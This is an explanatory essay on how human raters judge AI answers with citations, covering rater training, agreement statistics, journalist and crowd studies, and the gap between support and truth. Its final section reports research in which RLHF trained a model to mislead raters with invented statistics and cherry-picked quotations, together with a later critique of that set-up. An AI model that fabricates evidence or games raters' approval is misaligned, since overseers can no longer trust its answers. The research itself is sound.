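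Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's 69% of the time and GopherCite's only 42.9% of the time, partly because the two evaluations followed different procedures. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and these answers were better than average. They also showed raters the references and used different raters. They warn that the two figures are not comparable, and ranking the systems by them would mostly compare the procedures.

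WebGPT's contractors also had trouble noticing subtle fabrications, despite a degree, a paid trial and a seven-step procedure. The researchers believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because raters found such errors hard to spot.

### Training raters instead of selecting them

A different approach is to hire and train a small team. Rashkin and colleagues used nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, who worked under a project manager. The annotators were all native speakers of Indian English, and none had a background in linguistics.

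Training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which the annotators had to explain every rating in writing. The researchers read the explanations and rewrote the instructions to address common errors. They then inspected some of the later ratings and gave more feedback. The annotators collected cases they could not decide, and the researchers ruled on them and added the rulings on recurring problems to the guidelines. At the end, the team audited part of its own work. Five annotators judged each item, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

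In GopherCite's screening, a disagreement with the researchers counted against the rater. In the pilot, it could also mean that the instructions were unclear, and the written explanations helped the researchers tell which was the case, giving them a chance to discover their own mistakes. They still had the last word on hard cases, so their blind spots could get into the labels here too, but the rulings are written down in guidelines that other people can read and dispute. But nine colleagues who train together may settle on shared habits, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of how nine strangers would judge the same answers.

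At the TREC RAG Track, the teams that build the systems don't pick the people who judge them. This removes the conflict of interest that arises when researchers choose and train the raters of their own model. The track also puts competing systems under the same rules, which was never done for GopherCite and WebGPT. It draws on the resources of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is part of TREC, a series of evaluations that was in its 34th year in 2025. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, that year's track received more than 150 submissions for 105 long questions.

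The organisers also made the assessors' work easier by dividing each question into smaller topics. One question, about the impact of sport on society, became nine topics, including athletes' pay and inclusion. Assessors could then judge a document's relevance by counting the topics it covered. A document scored 2 if it covered one topic, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. Language models drafted the topics, and people reviewed and corrected them. Counting topics should leave less room for personal judgement than rating a document's relevance to the whole question, though assessors still have to agree on what "covering" a topic means.

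### Journalists as raters

A more recent study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used journalists as raters to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried it out with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. The 271 journalists rated answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

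The study used 30 core questions based on what audiences had typed into search engines, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose questions that many of the broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants and asked them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted these blocks for the test. The journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions, plus 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added.

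They did not know which assistant had written an answer. They judged each one on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts are right, with a separate question about direct quotations.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources that the assistant gives support its claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the answer makes clear which is which.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant adds a point of view that is not in the broadcaster's reporting.
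- **Context:** whether a reader who is not an expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

For each criterion, journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Journalists had to judge by the facts on the day the assistant answered, so later developments in a story did not count against it.

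The journalists first received written and video briefings with examples of minor and significant problems. This study relied on a review by editors, whereas GopherCite took a majority vote. Each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue for clear evidence and correct classification, and a central team then checked the data again. These checks should have caught many false alarms, but they were less likely to catch significant errors that a journalist had missed, because the main check started from the issues journalists had reported.

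Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The share of answers with significant issues differed greatly between assistants:

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
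| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini has by far the worst result in the first column, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. Its overall result comes mainly from sourcing, where an answer could fail because it gave no direct source. It also had significant quotation errors in about a fifth of the answers that contained quotations. The 45% includes answers with correct facts but no links, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Similarly, GopherCite's correct answer about Castleford counted as a failure.

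Results also varied by question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The last two questions were probably harder for the assistants because they involve fast-moving events or contested opinions, but such questions also give a rater more to object to, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

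Journalists can notice things that a rater who sees only an answer and a quotation would miss. Asked about Elon Musk, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. The journalist who rated the answer worked for Radio France and recognised the source as comedy. Gemini's link for the passage led to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results, however. They worry that assistants draw readers away from their websites, and the EBU and BBC use the results to call for action by AI companies and regulators. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one over another, but not from judging all of them too harshly. Independent raters from outside the news industry could have shown whether the journalists did so.

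The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants in February 2025. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content in that study introduced factual errors, the German broadcaster DW reported. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Part of the improvement may come from easier questions, because the later ones were less likely to be about developing stories, which are known to be difficult for assistants.

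In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU expressed interest in continuing the research on a rolling basis. A single round goes out of date quickly because it takes months to brief hundreds of journalists, then collect and check their ratings. The assistants answered the questions in May and June 2025, and by the time the results came out in October, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

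## How far do raters agree with each other and with experts?

Most studies that report agreement compare raters only with one another, but Rashkin and colleagues also compared theirs with experts. Their annotators in Hyderabad judged answers to conversational questions and summaries of news articles. Two of the researchers served as the experts and judged 50 examples of each. They used the same screens as the annotators and worked separately, then discussed their labels until they agreed. If they thought a case could go either way, they accepted both labels.

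### Consistent, but more lenient than the experts

The table gives the percentage of identical labels and, in brackets, Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa:

| Question | Two annotators | Annotator and experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the conversational answer clear? | 96% (0.91) | 81% (0.54) |
| Does the source support the conversational answer? | 89% (0.76) | 78% (0.54) |
| Is the news summary clear? | 80% (0.46) | 60% (−0.04) |
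| Does the article support the news summary? | 89% (0.69) | 86% (0.61) |

On all four questions, annotators agreed with each other more often than with the experts. Agreement with the experts was lowest on the clarity of summaries, where it was no better than chance.

When annotators and experts disagreed, it was mostly over vague wording, and the annotators tended to be lenient while the experts were critical. One summary reports that the broadcaster Charlie Stayt left out the letter "c" when he wrote "the word" on a whiteboard, but doesn't give the word. Annotators called this clear, but the experts did not. Another example answers a user who asks which charity John Mayer works for. The answer says that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002, and the source says the same but gives only the name "mayer". Annotators accepted the source as support, but the experts rejected it because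 the surname alone leaves some doubt that this is the same person.

Raters can agree with each other more often than with experts because they share habits. For example, two raters who both accept a bare surname as correct will agree on every such answer, but both will be wrong by the experts' standard.

A rough calculation shows that the annotators shared most of their leniency. When judging whether the source supports a conversational answer, an annotator disagreed with the experts 22% of the time. If annotators did so independently, two of them would give the same label to only 66% of answers (0.78² + 0.22²), but they agreed with each other on 89%. When two annotators disagree with each other, exactly one of them disagrees with the experts, so the 11% of answers on which they differed account for only 5.5 points of each annotator's 22%. The other 16.5 points come from answers on which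 both disagreed with the experts. So when one annotator disagreed with the experts, a second did too about three quarters of the time. This assumes that annotators agreed with each other as often on the 50 expert-rated examples as on the whole set.

The annotators may not have been wrong. The source on Mayer goes on to mention "exclusive john mayer items", so an annotator could accept it without being careless. The experts had also helped write the definition of attribution, and Rashkin and colleagues note that the experts did not necessarily have more practice at the task than the annotators. The 78% is probably best read as a measure of how well the written instructions conveyed what the researchers meant.

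An internal audit did not reveal the gap. A project lead from the annotators' own team rechecked about 4% of the conversational ratings and scored their quality at 99%. A reviewer who interprets the guidelines the same way as the team will approve most of its labels.

If raters are all lenient, the ranking of systems suffers little as long as every score rises by about the same amount. But vague wording caused most of the disagreements with the experts, so lenient raters will tend to favour a system that writes vaguely over one that writes precisely. They will also give scores that are too high by the experts' standard, which matters more when a study reports only one percentage for one system.

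### Why agreement ranges from 0.37 to 0.80

Later studies of similar judgements report very different levels of agreement. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, tested a method that attaches short quotations to each sentence a model writes. Song, Park and Kim (2026) built *MAVIS*, a benchmark of questions about images, and measured agreement on support in two tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had people check single facts from biographies written by language models.

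| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Agreement beyond chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | Whether documents support a single fact, yes or no | Five screened crowd workers | 0.80 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether a single fact is right, using the whole web | Three annotators | 0.77 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether a source supports a whole conversational answer, yes or no | Trained full-time annotators | 0.76 |
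| Song and colleagues | Whether documents support a sentence fully, partially or not at all | Graduate students, two per answer | 0.59 |
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Whether quotations fully support a sentence | Three screened crowd workers per sentence | 0.37 |

Much of the difference between 0.76 and 0.37 may come from the material rather than the quality of the raters. Slobodkin and colleagues' raters found between 80% and 94% of sentences fully supported, depending on the system and the task. If the share was 88% in the 101 sentences used to measure agreement, two raters would agree 79% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.37 would correspond to an observed agreement of about 87%. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators agreed only slightly more often, at 89%.

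Their alpha is so much higher because their answers were a more even mix of good and bad. They deliberately included models that had to answer without seeing the source, and annotators judged only 22% to 25% of those models' clear answers to be supported. If 88% of the answers had been good, the same 89% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.48. The 0.37 is still a poor result for finding bad sentences, but kappa can't be used to rank groups of raters unless we know how many bad answers each group saw.

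The treatment of partial support is another likely reason for the 0.37. Slobodkin and colleagues let raters choose full or partial support, among other options, but then counted partial support as a failure. Of 109 failed sentences, about 42% had partial support. One says that Obama's campaign finance report shows he can still attract major cash. The quotation refers only to "the president", which is presumably why the sentence earned only partial support. A rater who thinks it obvious which president is meant would choose full support, and once the labels are merged, this small difference counts as complete disagreement. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators faced much the same problem with John Mayer's surname and resolved it in the answer's favour.

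**The size of the unit** also seems to matter. Song and colleagues' agreement figure was 0.80 for single facts, rated by crowd workers, and 0.59 for sentences, rated by graduate students. The students had to pick out the claims in each sentence, then decide whether the documents supported all, some or none of them, so they could disagree about what the sentence claimed as well as about the evidence. The drop can't be attributed to length alone, because the number of labels, the raters and the origin of the text also differed between the two tasks. The crowd workers' higher agreement suggests that education matters less than the task.

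Zhao and colleagues' result also fits this pattern. Their raters searched the web freely to check 786 short, specific facts, such as who directed a film. Many pages usually repeat the same answer to such questions, so raters could agree even if they read different pages, and a rater who couldn't find the answer on one page could look at another. GopherCite's raters had to decide whether one particular quotation was enough, which leaves more room for opinion.

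Training probably helps, but the evidence is limited. When Rashkin and colleagues' annotators started on news summaries, the project lead approved 67% of the ratings checked. The figure rose to 87%, then 94%, and stayed at 100% from the fourth round on. But the 67% comes from only five or six ratings, and the lead was judging by the team's own standard. Slobodkin and colleagues invited 11 people who had done well on similar tasks, gave each of them personal feedback on five practice items, and kept six. Such feedback raises agreement only if it settles cases that come up later, such as whether "the president" is enough to identify Obama.

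**The length of the evidence** is the last factor. Of the four kinds of text that Rashkin and colleagues tested, news summaries had the lowest alpha for support, at 0.69 compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the others. The researchers suggest this is because annotators had to search a whole news article to check a summary, but read at most a passage to check a conversational answer. The amount of reading was a much bigger problem in a study of hotel descriptions.

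### A crowd study that went wrong

The hotel-search company trivago uses language models to write "highlights", short phrases that advertise a hotel. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood paid crowd workers to check whether hotel descriptions supported these highlights. Raters do the same kind of work when they check an answer against its cited sources, although the highlights don't answer a question.

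The researchers took more precautions than most. They ran three pilot studies, admitted only native English speakers from the UK or the US whose earlier work had an approval rate above 90%, and promised a bonus for passing the attention checks. They recruited 124 workers and spent almost £800, including the pilots. Each worker saw eight real highlights and two attention checks, and had to mark any wording that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description.

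Only 24% of workers passed the checks. One check paired the description of a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views across the Hudson River to New Jersey and Liberty Island.

Besides missing errors, workers marked many that didn't exist. Specialists at the company reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 pointed to no error. False alarms were more common for long descriptions, even though the instructions encouraged workers to use their browser's search function. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the description marked it as unsupported.

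Agreement between workers would not have revealed the false alarms that the specialists found. Two groups of workers marked the same highlights, and the researchers scored the overlap between their marks, with 1 meaning identical marks. The overlap was slightly higher for long descriptions (0.34) than for short ones (0.28), even though the specialists found more false alarms in the long ones. This small difference makes sense if a detail buried in a long text is hard for everyone to find.

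Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgements. One failed study can't establish that for every platform and design, and part of the problem may have been each worker's workload. In an earlier study of hotel highlights, 30 people gave each highlight a single overall verdict, and 19 to 22 of them, roughly two thirds, remained after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check, although this study had one check instead of two. About 85% passed the checks for GopherCite, where raters read a short quotation and ticked boxes. At least part of the remedy seems to be a simpler task and staff who have time to learn it, like the annotators in Hyderabad.

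### What a majority vote can fix

If three raters judge an answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on the word "independently". Imagine instead that 15% of the answers contain something that misleads every rater, such as a bare surname, and that raters make independent mistakes on the rest. If each rater is right about 94% of the time on those other answers, each is still right 80% of the time overall, but voting achieves much less:

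| | Independent mistakes | 15% of answers mislead everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 91% |

When raters share mistakes, the majority's accuracy could not rise above 85%, even with a thousand raters. The last row of the table shows that raters with shared mistakes also agree far more often, so a researcher who compared the two groups by agreement would choose the one whose majority is less accurate.

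Rashkin and colleagues' annotators seem to have mostly made the same mistakes, since they agreed with each other 89% of the time but with the experts 78% of the time. Adding more annotators would have done little to bring the majority label closer to the experts' label. An instruction about surnames would probably have helped more, because it would have changed every label involving surnames at once.

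Voting also hides how much raters agreed. If 20 people judge a hotel highlight, votes of 11 to 9 and 20 to 0 produce the same label, although the closer vote leaves more doubt. For the highlights with 19 to 22 verdicts, Schmidtová and colleagues kept the percentage of people who saw an error and treated disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Few studies can afford so many verdicts per item. With three or five raters, researchers can still report unanimous and split decisions separately, as Rashkin and colleagues recommend for future work.

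### When raters ask a chatbot

All of this assumes that the raters do the judging themselves. A crowd worker paid per task can save time by pasting the task into a chatbot and submitting the reply, and the usual safeguards do little to prevent this. Schmidtová and colleagues also gave the highlight about the Hudson River to language models, and two, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, passed the check that most of the workers had failed. A worker who used either model would have looked more careful than the average worker and earned the bonus. Written explanations, such as the seven words GopherCite's raters had to supply, are no better protection now, because a chatbot can write those too.

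The chatbot's judgement may still be poor on harder cases. In the same study, o3-mini missed most errors, while GPT-4o marked far too many and often gave nonsensical reasons. Both models are now old, but their results suggest that a "human" label could depend heavily on which chatbot the worker uses.

Chatbot use also undermines the main statistical safeguards, majority voting and agreement scores. When three workers consult the same model, their votes amount to little more than one opinion, so taking the majority corrects very little. Their agreement will probably rise, making the labels look more reliable. The problem is worst when researchers use the labels to test a model judge, because they may be comparing one language model with another and reporting the result as agreement with people.

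Readers of a published study usually can't tell whether its raters used chatbots. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) checked papers for 26 kinds of information about their human annotation, including pay, training and age, but not chatbot use. Supervised raters are easier to monitor than anonymous workers, which is one more argument for a small trained team.

### Can a reader check a published study?

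To judge a published score, a reader needs to know at least who the raters were, what instructions they had and how far they agreed. Many papers leave this out. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated text. Of these, 23% didn't report the number of raters and 15% didn't report the number of samples. Among papers that reported the numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 rated samples.

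Only 46% of the papers reported agreement between raters, and 9% reported statistical metrics. None used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many samples a study needs. 6% mentioned filtering out bad data, for example with attention checks. More than half of the papers reported at most 7 of the 20 details the reviewers looked for, even though the reviewers gave credit for any mention, however brief.

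The review covers text generation in general, and only 18 of the papers were about question answering, so the percentages may differ for factual answers. A paper can reasonably omit an agreement figure if its raters discussed each case until they agreed, since there may be nothing useful to calculate. Low agreement alone doesn't show whether the instructions were unclear or the question was a matter of opinion.

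Mei and colleagues include a short paragraph describing their own study as an example for others to follow. That paragraph reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Slips like this are a good reason to publish the individual labels along with the summary figures.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, after testing it on 72 tasks that people had labelled by hand. The tasks include building datasets as well as evaluating models. Their data show a large change in who does the work:

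| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters came from crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Raters had specialised knowledge | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| The paper's authors were the raters | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Guidelines were available and complete enough to reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| The paper mentions training for raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |

The move from crowd workers to specialists should help with difficult material, but it makes comparison with older studies harder. The growing use of authors as raters is more worrying, because they have an interest in the result and may recognise their own system's answers. Reporting has improved, but most papers still don't publish usable guidelines or mention training. Across the whole period, about 60% of tasks had no measure of agreement, including some with only one rater, where agreement can't be measured.

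Papers document their annotation process less well when they use people to evaluate a model than when they use people to build a dataset. A likely reason is that a dataset is the main product of its paper, whereas an evaluation may take up a few lines near the end. In 2022, the main computational-linguistics conferences introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about annotation. Reporting was already improving by then, and has improved more slowly since. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement, but they can't rule out that it helped in other ways.

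These gaps make studies hard to repeat. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research led by Anja Belz, which found that many human evaluations can't be fully reproduced because the papers omit essential information about raters, materials, instructions and procedures. The title of a 2023 paper from that research lists the obstacles as "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

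When an evaluation is repeated, similar overall scores can hide raters' disagreements and mistakes. In the hotel study, two groups of workers in effect carried out the same evaluation and marked almost the same number of errors, 320 and 315, but they mostly objected to different words. About half of the marks that specialists checked were false alarms.

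## Does a favourable rating mean that the answer is true?

Raters can follow their instructions, agree with one another and still approve a false answer. Menick and colleagues found this when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead a model to repeat misconceptions and fictions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers to be supported and plausible, but only 22.2% of the same answers passed when raters judged them for truth.

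### The same answers, rated twice

For the first rating, raters used the normal GopherCite screen, which showed each answer next to its quotation. For the second, they saw the answer without the quotation and judged whether it was truthful and informative. An answer counted as truthful if it described the literal truth about the real world, and as informative if it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. "I don't know" would be truthful but not informative.

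Raters didn't need to do any research for the second rating, because they could see TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers on the screen. In effect, they had an answer key and only had to decide which entries the model's answer matched.

Nearly all of GopherCite's failures on the second rating were false answers, since 96.9% of its answers were informative but only 22.4% were truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, 36.9% of all answers passed the first rating despite being false, which is at least 62% of the answers that passed. Gopher, the language model GopherCite is built on, did about as well without quotations, with 21.2% of its answers both truthful and informative. More of its answers were truthful (31.0%), but fewer were informative (82.2%).

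TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, so the 62% is a poor guide to ordinary searches. For a typical query from Natural Questions, the obvious source is usually right, so far fewer supported answers should be false.

### Wings and burning houses

Two of GopherCite's answers were rated plausible and supported but failed the truth rating. When asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", it answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the drink's slogan as "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of Guy Montag, a fireman in the novel "Fahrenheit 451" whose job is to burn outlawed books and the houses that contain them.

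Neither quotation actually supports its answer. The first is evidence about an advertising slogan, and the second describes a character in a novel. Raters also had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they realised the claims weren't literally true, so they had apparently taken "supported" to mean that the quotation matched the answer.

Menick and colleagues give two explanations. One, already mentioned, is that their rating data hardly covered satire or fiction. Raters didn't accept every answer based on such material, though. When GopherCite used a joke article to explain the lines on a person's palm ("you are a heartless pig"), raters marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported.

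The other explanation is the format. GopherCite has to support its answer with a quote, and a true answer to the Red Bull question would be that the drink doesn't give anyone wings. Hardly anyone has written this on a web page, so there is almost nothing to quote. The format works better for well-known myths. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and supported this with a quote from an article debunking the 10% myth.

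The two explanations call for different remedies. Adding a few examples from novels and advertisements to the instructions would probably have led raters to reject "wings". The supported-and-plausible rate would then have been closer to the truth rate, but GopherCite would still have had no true answer that it could support. DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), suggests letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of a Red Bull advertisement. That would help with jokes and fiction, but not with a false statement on a serious website.

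### What a short quotation cannot prove

A common reply is that support was never meant to establish truth. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, argue that it is difficult to decide whether a claim is true for all but the simplest claims. Support is a narrower property that raters can check, and a good citation lets readers decide whether to trust the source. Menick and colleagues list several other ways in which support and truth can differ, and the reply is a better answer to some of them than to others.

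The reply is strongest for unreliable sources, because a reader who sees that a claim comes from a page of strawberry trivia can discount it. But readers have to look at the source, and Liu and colleagues concede that many may not bother when an answer sounds helpful and confident. Restricting a model to trusted websites wouldn't solve the problem, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list of trusted sites would cover every subject.

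An answer can cherry-pick its evidence, for example by quoting a real study that several later studies failed to replicate. The quotation supports the answer and the source may be respectable, but the reader sees no mention of the later studies. To find them, the reader would have to do the research that the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary. Menick and colleagues suggest using a second model to look for evidence against the answer.

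**Contested claims.** An answer can present one side of a dispute, or a majority opinion, as settled fact. Readers can recognise the view as an opinion if the answer attributes it to the people who hold it. Raters may well give the same label to an answer that states the view flatly and quotes someone who agrees, even though its readers never learn that there is a dispute.

Some true answers can't be supported by a short quotation. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is true, but to support it with quotations a model would have to go through every president's occupations. Another example from Menick and colleagues is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam", which someone would have to check by counting. Raters who follow the instructions must reject such answers even when they are right.

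The rating is too generous in the first three cases and too harsh in the last, so the percentage of supported answers could be higher or lower than the percentage of true ones. The reply gives a good reason to measure support, but not to treat the result as a measure of accuracy.

### Helpful answers with poor citations

Even when a rating is used only to measure whether evidence supports an answer, its reliability depends on how carefully the rater checks that evidence. Liu and colleagues compared how useful answers seemed with how well their citations supported them. They put 1,450 queries, including questions from Natural Questions and ELI5, to each of four commercial search engines from early 2023 that wrote answers with citations. They screened crowd workers with a practice task, and 34 took part. The workers first rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an answer was helpful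 and informative, then checked its sentences against the cited pages.

| Search engine | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Average | 4.50 | 74.5% | 51.5% |

The engine with the best citations had the lowest usefulness score, and the one with the worst citations had the highest. The correlation between these two columns is −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, but it comes from only four averages, and the usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points.

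Liu and colleagues suspect that answers with better citations tended to get lower ratings because they copied more from web pages, not because raters liked bad citations. A copied sentence is nearly always supported by the page it came from, but it may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

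YouChat's result is more worrying. Raters found its answers the most useful, so a study that measured only usefulness would have ranked it first, but its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine.

More recent evidence comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 12,000 votes from a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous search-enabled models and vote for the better answer. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model label whether each citation supported its claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no clear association with votes.

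This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked. The voters were also ordinary users whom nobody had asked to check sources. Raters with a "supported" box to tick have more reason to read the quotation, and the low scores for deliberately bad evidence in the GopherCite study suggest that its raters did read it. But preference votes seem to be a poor measure of citation quality.

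### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many mistakes raters find. They told five language models to answer in different styles, for example in a cautious and uncertain way or authoritatively and persuasively. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and answering "how to" questions, such as how to make sloe gin. Crowd workers marked errors without knowing about the style instructions, and the researchers checked a sample themselves:

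| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Cautious answers may really have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

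The researchers checked about 60 answers in each of five styles, so the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing for, which may have made them check assertive answers more closely. Still, the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain.

An earlier part of the study shows that a judgement on one question can affect another. As an attention check, the researchers showed workers some answers to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors. GopherCite's raters judged plausibility and support on the same screen, so a similar effect could have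 made those labels less independent than they look.

### Arguments can change what seems plausible

Current models often explain their answers, and an explanation can affect even judgements of common sense. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense benchmarks, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. Five people then rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one argument or both. Ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. These are the averages for Social IQA, the benchmark about social situations:

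| Argument shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Each kind of argument made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument in favour raised the rating of a wrong answer by about half a point but lowered the rating of a right answer. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. They may take an explanation of why an answer is plausible as a sign that it is only plausible.

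Showing both sides didn't restore the original difference, which is a problem for proposals to correct one-sided evidence by adding the other side. On the second benchmark, CommonsenseQA, showing both arguments reduced the difference by less, from 1.94 to 1.46. These answers are rarely certain or impossible, and the arguments contained no new evidence, so the result may not apply to questions about checkable facts. It does suggest that a plausibility rating can depend on whether the model's answer came with an explanation.

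In a November 2026 test, Jones, Wong and colleagues had a model try to persuade people of answers that were objectively right or wrong (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first experiment the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and it was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The first four pieces of advice were all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others.

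When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they became more careful. On the fifth question, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without this feedback, a bad record did not make an adviser less persuasive. Across the experiments, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. In the first experiment, advisers were also not clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth.

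Raters usually work without such feedback, because the researchers who hire them often don't know the correct answers either. A few practice items with known labels, like GopherCite's attention checks, are a partial substitute. But Jones and colleagues studied conditions that favour persuasion, since the model could respond to each objection and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. A fixed answer should be less persuasive, and they did find that conversations swayed people much more than a plain hint naming the answer.

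### Training a model to win approval

In these experiments, the model had instructions to be assertive or persuasive. A model might also learn to write this way without instructions if its developers train it on raters' approval. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to write answers that get high scores from a reward model like GopherCite's.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had a small model, Llama 2 7B, choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare the correctness of the model's answers with raters' approval of them. They hired 35 people experienced in this kind of reading, gave them three minutes per item with the story available, and paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50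 for a wrong one.

Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose one. The trained model invented convincing statistics and quotations, picked fragments of the story that seemed to support its answer, and contradicted itself less.

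Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that in roughly 86% to 88% of cases the language model no longer had enough text to work out the answer. The reward model was never given the story. Training therefore could not teach the language model to answer correctly, and instead rewarded it for sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the problem disappeared.

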